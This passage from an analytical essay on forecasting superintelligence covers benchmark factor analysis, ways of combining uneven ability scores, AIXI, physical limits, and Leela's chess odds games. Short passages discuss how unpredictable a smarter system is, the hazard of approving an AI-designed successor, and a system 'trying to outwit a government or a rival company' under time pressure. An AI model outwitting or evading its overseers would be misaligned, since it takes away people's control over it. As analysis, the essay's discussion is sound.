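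Silver and Sutton share part of the worry. They point out that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. But they think a system can escape inherited ideas by making predictions, running experiments and learning from the results. They don't require it to have experiences in Lerchner's sense.

AlphaZero is the best evidence against the strongest version of the barrier. It had no human games to imitate, so it must have learned on its own what makes a position good, and people then learned from its play. However, its designers gave it the board, pieces and rules as symbols, so it never had to identify the objects in its world, which a scientist may have to do.

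The mathematical results of 2026 are more impressive but harder to interpret. Besides the proof about fluid flow, Genewein and colleagues list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in a form software can check. Results like these show that AI can go beyond what people had proved, but people had stated the conjecture and defined its terms. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's categories to class most of AI's achievements so far as new combinations of familiar ideas or discoveries within an existing way of thinking. They class none as the creation of a new way of thinking. It would be stronger evidence if an AI invented a definition that mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier.

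The barrier wouldn't necessarily rule out superintelligence, since a large group of systems using existing concepts might still outperform human organisations. If systems can cross the barrier only through physical experiments, progress would depend partly on how fast chemicals react and cells grow, however fast the systems think.

### Forecasting a system that isn't finished

This picture is harder to turn into a concrete forecast than the others, where a forecaster can extend a trend in a model's test scores or multiply the number of copies. A learner's skills depend on the work people give it, what it can measure while doing that work and how soon it finds out whether it was right. Two learners that start out identical could have very different skills after a year if one had worked in a chip factory and the other in a school.

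An alternative is to forecast how quickly the system learns. *Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) proposes tests of this kind, including one in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar game without a manual, but reports no results. For jobs, a possible human baseline is Patel's guess that a new researcher at Sutskever's company takes about six months to become useful. A forecast could give the probability that, by a certain date, an AI system will become useful there in a week.

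A system that mastered AI research in a week, because its experiments finished overnight, might still need years to become a good surgeon or diplomat. A forecaster would therefore have to estimate its learning speed separately for jobs with quick and slow feedback, and also guess which jobs companies would let it practise.

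## How separate abilities add up, or fail to

A learner that has practised only some jobs will be better at some things than at others, and so will a general model, a crowd of its copies or a network of specialists. Whether any of them counts as superintelligent therefore depends on how one combines very unequal abilities.

### GPT-5, ability by ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two OpenAI models in detail. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The paper scores models on ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists have built from a century of test results. A model can earn up to ten points for each ability on tasks like those psychologists set for people, and a total of 100 means AGI.

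| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Write a clear, well-organised text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
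| Long-term memory storage | Keep applying a user's corrections over time | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Notice what is missing from a pictured object | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Keep a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores are out of date, but the unevenness has probably grown at the top. General models have since done new mathematics and much longer software tasks, while continual learning and physical work remain weak points. (These achievements belong to several systems, so no single model necessarily has all of them.)

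The ten-point scale can't measure this growth, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and a model that proves new theorems would get the same ten points. Scores for speed are also capped, so a model that reads several books in seconds gets only the one point available for reading speed, then loses points for being slow with pictures and a mouse. The scale suits a definition of AGI because it shows where a system falls short of an educated adult, but it can't show how far a system surpasses people.

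### Percentiles and missing bodies

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. It proposes giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's score on a faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the scoring only with hypothetical systems, and they say good tests are scarce for all four faculties named above.

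Percentile scores also have a maximum. A system that beats everyone in a sample of a thousand people can't score any higher, and the sample is unlikely to include the world's best specialist in any field.

One example profile is a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties. Few people would match this profile, though it sounds average. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be one in eleven. A machine that matched the profile would be better balanced than most of the people it was compared with.

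Any profile also depends on which abilities are on the list. The theory of human abilities behind the ten-domain definition includes sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes putting half the total weight on sensory and motor ability and half on four kinds of reasoning. A system with no physical skill would lose nothing under the first scheme but could not score above 50 per cent under the second.

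### Do abilities rise together?

If one underlying ability drove all the others, an uneven profile would matter less, because progress anywhere would bring progress everywhere. Psychologists have argued about this in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They study it with factor analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between test-takers a single hidden quantity could account for. Researchers now apply it to AI, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests:

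$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here x is the score of model i on test j, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The model's general level is g, and λ (lambda), called the loading, is how strongly scores on the test depend on g. The remainder, e, is specific to that model on that test. A loading of 0.9 means the general level accounts for 81 per cent (0.9 squared) of the variance in models' scores on that test.

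Several studies have found one large common factor. The largest sample is in a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, as reported in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also analyzes how the factor has changed over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers newer models. Epoch AI used the data behind its capabilities index for *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which it published after Google released Gemini 3.

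| Study | Models | Tests | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 per cent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 per cent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | About half |

For people, the usual share is 40 to 60 per cent. But these percentages aren't directly comparable. Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that, unlike factor analysis, this method also picks up noise from individual tests. The result depends on the number of tests as well. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains this share:

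$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5 per cent of the variance across four tests and about 51 per cent across forty. Epoch AI's "about half" is therefore stronger evidence of a common factor than it looks, and Krakauer's 90 per cent is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

Differences in release date inflate the figures further, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. In the same way, children's heights correlate with their vocabularies because older children are taller and know more words. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that comparing models from many different years raises such numbers. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so much of it remained.

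Krakauer also thinks the factor is breaking up. On four tests, the factor explained 92 per cent of the differences among models from the year to March 2024, 80 per cent over the following months, and 64 per cent from September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. But the last figure is based on only four models, and by then the best models were close to the maximum on some of the tests. Small differences near a maximum are mostly noise, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities still move together.

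As a second sign of specialisation, he notes that seven of the ten pairs among his five tests correlate negatively once the common factor is removed. But his factor weights the tests almost equally, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that scores above the factor's prediction on one test has to score below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The pairs that remained clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

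### What a common factor can't show

Scores on the tests may agree because the tests are alike. Krakauer's five tests are two on mathematics and one each on general knowledge, coding and science. None involves folding laundry or remembering a colleague's preferences for a year. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75 per cent partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI did find that scores agreed nearly as well across categories as within them (0.68 against 0.79), but the only named categories were mathematics, coding and reasoning, with everything else grouped as "other".

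A strong common factor is also compatible with a jagged profile. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 at folding laundry. The scores correlate perfectly, but every model is still very bad at folding laundry. Factor analysis describes the differences between models and discards each test's average, so it misses the gap between mathematics and laundry.

Benchmark scores also don't show why they rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of that work at once because their customers want every ability.

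The variation left after removing the common factor offers a little evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second component, barely distinguishable from chance, on which models score high if they are good at working with software on a user's behalf and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The training experiments with pictures suggest the same thing, since they did little for general language ability.

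The two worlds lead to very different forecasts of superintelligence. In the deep world, a model that became superhuman at mathematics would also get better at legal reasoning and planning, so forecasters could use one trend line for every ability. In the contingent world, each ability improves as long as somebody pays for the data and computing to train it, so models would be weak at tasks with little market demand. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what the models have trained on.

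### Five scores, five totals

Suppose that the best human scores 100 on each of five abilities, and that an AI system scores 200, 180, 110, 60 and 30. Here are some ways of combining its scores:

| Rule | Result | Compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 200 | Far above |
| Mean | 116 | Above |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 93 | Slightly below |
| Harmonic mean | 72 | Well below |
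| Worst score | 30 | Far below |

Nothing about the system changes from row to row. The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts them into one formula for n scores s:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The formula gives the ordinary mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati argues for low values of p because the ordinary mean can make a system look general even if it fails completely at something essential. By his calculation, GPT-5 scores 58 when p is 1 (from slightly different figures than the 57 above), 16 when p is 0, and 0 when p is −1. He recommends averaging the scores across values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24.

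GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 mostly reflects the value Fourati substitutes for a zero. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which would make the whole geometric mean zero, so he replaces that score with a millionth of full marks. A hundredth would have given about 39, and a billionth about 8. His larger point still holds, though. Raising memory storage to 30 per cent would add only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but would lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

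The results of strict rules also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 gets about 60 per cent for hearing, but Fourati's table splits that into full marks for recognising speech, 67 per cent for its voice, and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. The geometric mean of those parts is close to zero. By the same method, a capable person who can't hold a tune would also score close to zero for hearing. Anyone would score zero on something if the abilities were divided finely enough, so anyone who uses a rule based on the worst score needs to justify the divisions.

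The mean depends on the scale used for each ability. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where every degree is the same size. Nobody can say in what sense the system's 200 is twice the human 100. If another equally reasonable scale put that score at 120, the mean would drop from 116 to 100 and the system would only tie with the best humans, though it would still beat them on three abilities.

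Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores but warn against trusting the total. A system could score 90 per cent with a zero for memory storage, and its amnesia would severely limit what it could do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes their definition to require that a system match humans in all ten abilities. On this reading, GPT-5, which scores 57 per cent, fails the test rather than counting as 57 per cent of an AGI.

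Definitions of superintelligence are ambiguous in the same way. The invented system has only three of the five abilities, so it fails the "virtually all tasks" standard of Genewein and colleagues. But the Legg-Hutter score behind that standard is an average, so a system can score well by being extremely good at some things even if it is poor at others. The definition by Imas and colleagues is close to the last row of the table.

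None of these rules is right for all work. If each of the five abilities corresponds to a separate job, and people can do the jobs the machine is bad at, its low scores hardly matter because they can give it only the first three jobs. If customers give it all five jobs, the mean roughly describes the service they get. Fourati's stricter rules make sense when one job needs all five abilities at once.

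### Twenty steps

Long projects are often of the last kind. Suppose a project has twenty steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. The chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{20}$$

If a project has twenty steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent of its projects. If its success rate on one step falls to 50 per cent, it finishes 41 per cent. Making the other nineteen steps perfect would raise this only to 50 per cent, while raising the weak step to 90 per cent would bring it to 74. A developer who wants reliable projects should therefore work on the weak step, even if progress there is slow and attracts little attention.

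The effect of a weak step depends on why it fails. If the failures are random and the system can detect them, it can try again. At a step with a 50 per cent success rate, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, and the system then finishes about 72 per cent of its projects. But the same 50 per cent could mean that half of all projects need a skill the system lacks. In that case, the system and all its copies will fail those projects however often they try.

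### Who does the weak step?

If a human specialist who succeeds 95 per cent of the time took over that step, the project's chance of success would rise back to about 78 per cent, nearly as high as if the system had no weakness. But relying on a person would limit the project's speed. If each step takes a person one day, then by Amdahl's law the project can go at most twenty times as fast as it would with people alone, however quickly the system does the other nineteen steps.

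There may not be enough specialists, either. One copy of the system, working around the clock at a minute a step, could do its nineteen steps about 75 times a day, which would keep 75 specialists busy. A million copies would need 75 million. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks still requiring people will become economic bottlenecks, which will increase the pressure to automate them. That pressure would gradually raise the low points of the profile, at least where the obstacle is a lack of money rather than a missing method.

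Tools don't have this limitation, since a company can run as many calculators as it likes, but people disagree about whether tools count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its makers have built in, because this is what people will use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it better software, as though a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

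Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store long-term memories can keep a whole project's documents in its working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability. Holding everything in working memory takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it breaks down on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

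Burnell and colleagues have the better approach for predicting how well a system will do a familiar job, since a client doesn't care whether a correct answer came from memory or from a search. The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues matters for jobs nobody has tried yet, where a workaround may stop working without warning. Evaluators could test for this by giving a system similar projects of different lengths, from a day to a couple of months, and checking whether its results get worse once its notes no longer fit in working memory.

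## What theory can say in advance about systems better than people

Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, but mathematics and physics limit what it could do. Chess shows how such limits apply in practice, because machines have played it better than people for a quarter of a century.

### An average over every computable world

Genewein and colleagues tie their levels of ability to the Legg-Hutter score, which comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and, as in reinforcement learning, a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent keeps both if it guesses how many heads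 will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time, but an agent that notices a strong bias should change its guess.

They then define the score of an agent π (pi):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have no short description. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that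 takes 10.

The score is a weighted average of how well the agent does in every computable world, and simple worlds count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues used to argue against general systems, doesn't apply to this score because it assumes that all problems count equally.

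Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's scale. It could only play chess, and the scale gives little weight to tasks that take many bits to describe. A crude program that records which actions have paid off, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that some learning algorithms might do about as well, because human brains are specialised for human senses. The scale therefore has a known maximum but no mark for the human level, which makes it awkward to use for defining superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say they don't mean it literally.

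### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially assigns higher probability to simpler ones. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it relative to the others. It then evaluates every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. If both coins in the guessing game came up heads twenty times in a row, AIXI would assign most of the probability to simple programs that always produce two heads, and would guess two.

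Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none can beat its average performance across environments under the same weights. Its prediction method also makes the fewest mistakes on average across computable environments. This limits how fast any system, including the eager student Sutskever imagines, can learn from a given amount of data. AIXI starts with no knowledge, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with an untrained network and its training method, not with a trained model.

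No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Confirming that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will. Even if K were known for every environment, planning would be impossible in practice, because with only two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are about 10³⁰ different histories of fifty steps.

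The score has the same problem, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. AIXI also can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this.

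Computable approximations to AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, although the simplest need enormous increases for each small gain. Genewein and colleagues think today's language models resemble these approximations, because training a network to predict text on every subject is a limited form of AIXI's universal prediction. Adding search and planning would bring the network closer to the full agent. They conclude that current methods might reach ASI without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but call the argument incomplete. It also doesn't indicate how much computing power this would take.

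### Whose machine, and which worlds?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But the score uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Hutter himself helped to show how badly the choice of weights can distort the scores. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes weights that put 99.9 per cent on a single world, where one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and the other leads to nothing for ever. On a scale from 0 to 1, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, however stupid it is, and every other agent scores below 0.001. By choosing the machine, we can bring any computable agent,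 even one that does nothing, as close as we like to the top score, or bring a given AIXI close to zero.

A bad choice of reference machine can make the agent act badly, as well as distort its intelligence score. Leike and Hutter construct an AIXI that starts out nearly certain that any departure from some habit will end all future reward. It keeps to the habit as long as doing so yields some reward, so it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong. They call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity altogether, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

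Another objection is that the score mostly measures performance in worlds nobody cares about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents which already know a good deal about Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. The score also gives complex worlds far less weight than simple ones. If a world with hospitals and law courts takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a simple guessing game, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹ times that of the game, so a system could become superb at medicine and law with almost no change in its score.

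Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the average to tasks of present or future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. With a strict restriction, AIXI would lose many of its guarantees. Either change would require someone to decide which tasks matter, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on human interests.

### Limits on any system

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that apply to every system, however it works:

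| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light; computing that uses no energy to erase information | Much more efficient chips |
| Real time | Finding out how long a drug makes mice live before the mice have died | Simulation, where it is accurate enough |
| Handling matter | Building things instantly; some arrangements of matter altogether | Faster factories and better designs |
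| Observation | Knowing what nothing has recorded; perfectly precise measurement | Choosing more informative measurements |
| Complexity | Exact answers to every case of some problems in a practical time | Approximate answers, and exact ones to easy cases |
| Logic | One program that can tell whether any given program will stop | Answers for many particular programs |

The speed of light most constrains systems spread over a large area. Two computers on opposite sides of the Earth need at least 0.13 seconds to exchange a question and an answer along its surface, and a processor running a billion steps a second completes 130 million steps in that time. A planet-wide ASI would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally, which would make it more like a federation than a single mind.

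The energy limit is much further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Today's chips use far more than this minimum.

The limits from complexity theory are less certain than the others because many depend on unproved conjectures. Most computer scientists believe, for example, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns how quickly the time needed to solve such problems must grow with their size. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI output includes candidate refutations of this hypothesis. If one of them is correct, AI will have helped disprove a conjecture behind some of its own supposed limits.

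### Perfect chess and very good chess

Even the firm limits rarely settle a practical question. Playing provably perfect chess requires working out the result of every line of play that matters, and chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If the one-gigawatt data centre ran at the energy limit and erased only one bit per position, checking them all would take more than 40 million years. Shortcuts would reduce the time, but Genewein and colleagues still conclude that an ASI will not play provably perfect chess.

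Playing chess better than any human takes far less computation than playing it perfectly. Strong programs run on home computers, examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities and estimating the rest. The proof that perfect play is out of reach is correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone forecast Kasparov's defeat.

A useful negative result would have to show both that a problem is hard to solve exactly and that no good approximation exists. Encryption may be such a problem, because a guess at a secret key that is 99 per cent right would not decrypt the message. But nobody has proved that the common ciphers are hard to break, and an attacker might instead get the key from a careless employee.

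Few theoretical results say in advance what systems better than people will be like, and Genewein and colleagues suspect that theory can't supply them for many of the problems people care about. They draw on a result about compression. Shortening a file below a certain length loses some detail, and in general nobody can calculate in advance how good the best version of a given length will be. Finding out requires running the candidate programs. If other hard problems are similar, the only way to learn how well a method that needs little computation works is to find it and try it. Forecasters would then have to rely mainly on measured trends and use theory as a supplement.

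### The winner but not the moves

Chess players measure their strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It converts the difference between two players' ratings, R, into the first player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50 per cent. A lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91 per cent. For a lead of 700, the power of ten is 10⁻¹·⁷⁵, or about 0.018, so the expected score is 1 divided by 1.018, or about 98 per cent. Over a hundred games, that could mean 96 wins and 4 draws, or 98 wins and 2 losses.

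The formula contains no information about the moves. A spectator who knows the ratings can be almost sure who will win but have no idea whether the game will last 25 moves or 90, or whether the winner will sacrifice a queen. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised expert commentators and turned out to be very effective.

If a stronger player's advantage lies in finding better moves, a weaker player cannot predict exactly what those moves will be. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. The idea goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed that writers run into trouble when they invent characters more intelligent than themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named *Vingean uncertainty*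 after him, to describe becoming less confident about what a more intelligent program will do and more confident about the result.

A stronger player's unpredictability differs from ordinary randomness because we are confident that the player will win. A program that picks legal moves at random is just as hard to predict, but everyone knows it will lose. Surprising moves are therefore poor evidence of superior ability. Arbital adds that even a system less competent than people could surprise them merely by searching among options they find hard to think about.

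Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove formally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people. Many individual actions are still easy to predict. In chess, for example, a beginner can usually guess that a player who has just lost a queen will recapture if it is safe. The limit also applies only to unaided people, since someone with a second copy of a chess program could run it from the same position and often see the move in advance.

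Outside games, predicting the result is harder than the chess example suggests. The rules of chess define a win, and Deep Blue's programmers built it to seek one. Someone who knows that a system is very good at achieving its aims can predict little about the outcome without also knowing what those aims are. A developer who lets an AI design its own successor faces this problem. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that the designer has to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will see or do, so the decision must depend on more general facts about it, such as what it is trying to achieve.

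### A rook down

Once a chess player can expect to score 98 per cent against an opponent, further improvement hardly changes the results of even games. Removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game starts is one way to see how far play can improve beyond the human level. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that learned from its own games much as AlphaZero did, has versions that specialise in playing with this handicap.

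Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test. Seventeen players with an average rating of 2166 played 31 games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed while playing up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71 per cent. Under Elo's formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and probably better than their ratings, which makes the result more impressive.

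An advantage over people is partly skill at giving them hard problems. Leela started from positions that a perfect opponent would always win, so it could succeed only if people made mistakes, though a few were enough. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with over 90. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that the best moves matter much less in these games than keeping up the tension, and that the program often has to make its position even worse to create chances.

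The results against grandmasters depend heavily on the clock:

| Handicap | Opponent | Pace | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | Rapid | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
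| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |

Nakamura's scores come from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Lenderman's from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and Benjamin's from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Each player gets about a minute in a bullet game, a few minutes in blitz and hours in a classical game. The grandmaster Awonder Liang's results followed the same pattern within one match at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He lost six and drew four of the ten fastest games, but won one and drew three of the others.

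In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, succeeded. People took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela.

Kaufman estimates that in classical (slow) chess, the engine Leela would be evenly matched with an international master if it played without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster if it played without a knight. At rook odds, Leela performs almost 600 rating points better in blitz than in classical games. Superhuman skill can therefore overcome a large disadvantage, but only up to a limit that depends on how long people have to think. A system trying to outwit a government or a rival company would have a much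 easier time if its opponents had minutes to respond rather than a month.

### Where better thinking runs out

On some tasks, no system can exceed the human level. An attentive adult can play perfect noughts and crosses, so an ASI could only draw against one. In Legg and Hutter's coin game, no agent can expect to win more than half the time if the coins are fair.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a large improvement in measurement extends a forecast only slightly. AI Impacts, a research group, works this out for a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an initial error the width of an atom becomes as wide as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring five times as precisely would extend the forecast by one bounce. Predicting 24 bounces would require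 locating the ball to within about a 240-millionth of an atom's width, and no amount of intelligence could replace that measurement.

Weather is chaotic, which limits how far ahead it can be forecast. If small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the whole atmosphere a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Better models could still do much more with existing measurements, so forecasts may be able to improve a good deal before they reach the limit. But a system far better than people at chess could not use that ability to predict which days will be wet next summer.

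Someone can sometimes control a system without being able to predict it. A pinball player with flippers doesn't need to foresee 12 bounces, because every hit is a chance to correct the ball's path. Similarly, an ASI running an electricity grid couldn't know how hard the wind would blow on a given day next month, but it might be better than any human planner at working out how much storage to build and when to fill it.

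## Measuring ability above the human level

Chess ratings can still rank programs that no person can beat, because the programs can play one another and the rules decide who wins. Most intellectual work has no such rules for deciding who did better. Instead, people write the answer keys, judge the essays and set the scores to beat, all of which gets harder once the system being tested is better than they are.

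### Keys, judges and baselines

An answer key contains what its authors believed when they wrote it. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in the key to a hard exam are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95, while a system that makes the same five mistakes scores 100. These errors matter little when most candidates score about 40, but they decide the ranking near the top of the scale.

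Judges can mark work that has no answer key, such as a business plan or a legal brief, and they can often recognise work better than their own. Almost any chess player can recognise a checkmate they could not have reached against a strong opponent. But judges who can't follow an argument have to go by how clear and confident it sounds, and a system can make an argument sound clearer and more confident without improving it.

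Human baselines are expensive. METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model fails half the time. Finding it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would require far more human work. If three people each did 100 tasks that take a month (about 170 working hours), METR would have to pay for 51,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and newer models might appear before the results did.

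Some tasks, such as the decade-long projects in DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, have no human time at all because no individual could finish them.

### How quickly the tests filled up

A test is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. According to Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years. Two tests did so faster than that or nearly so: FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

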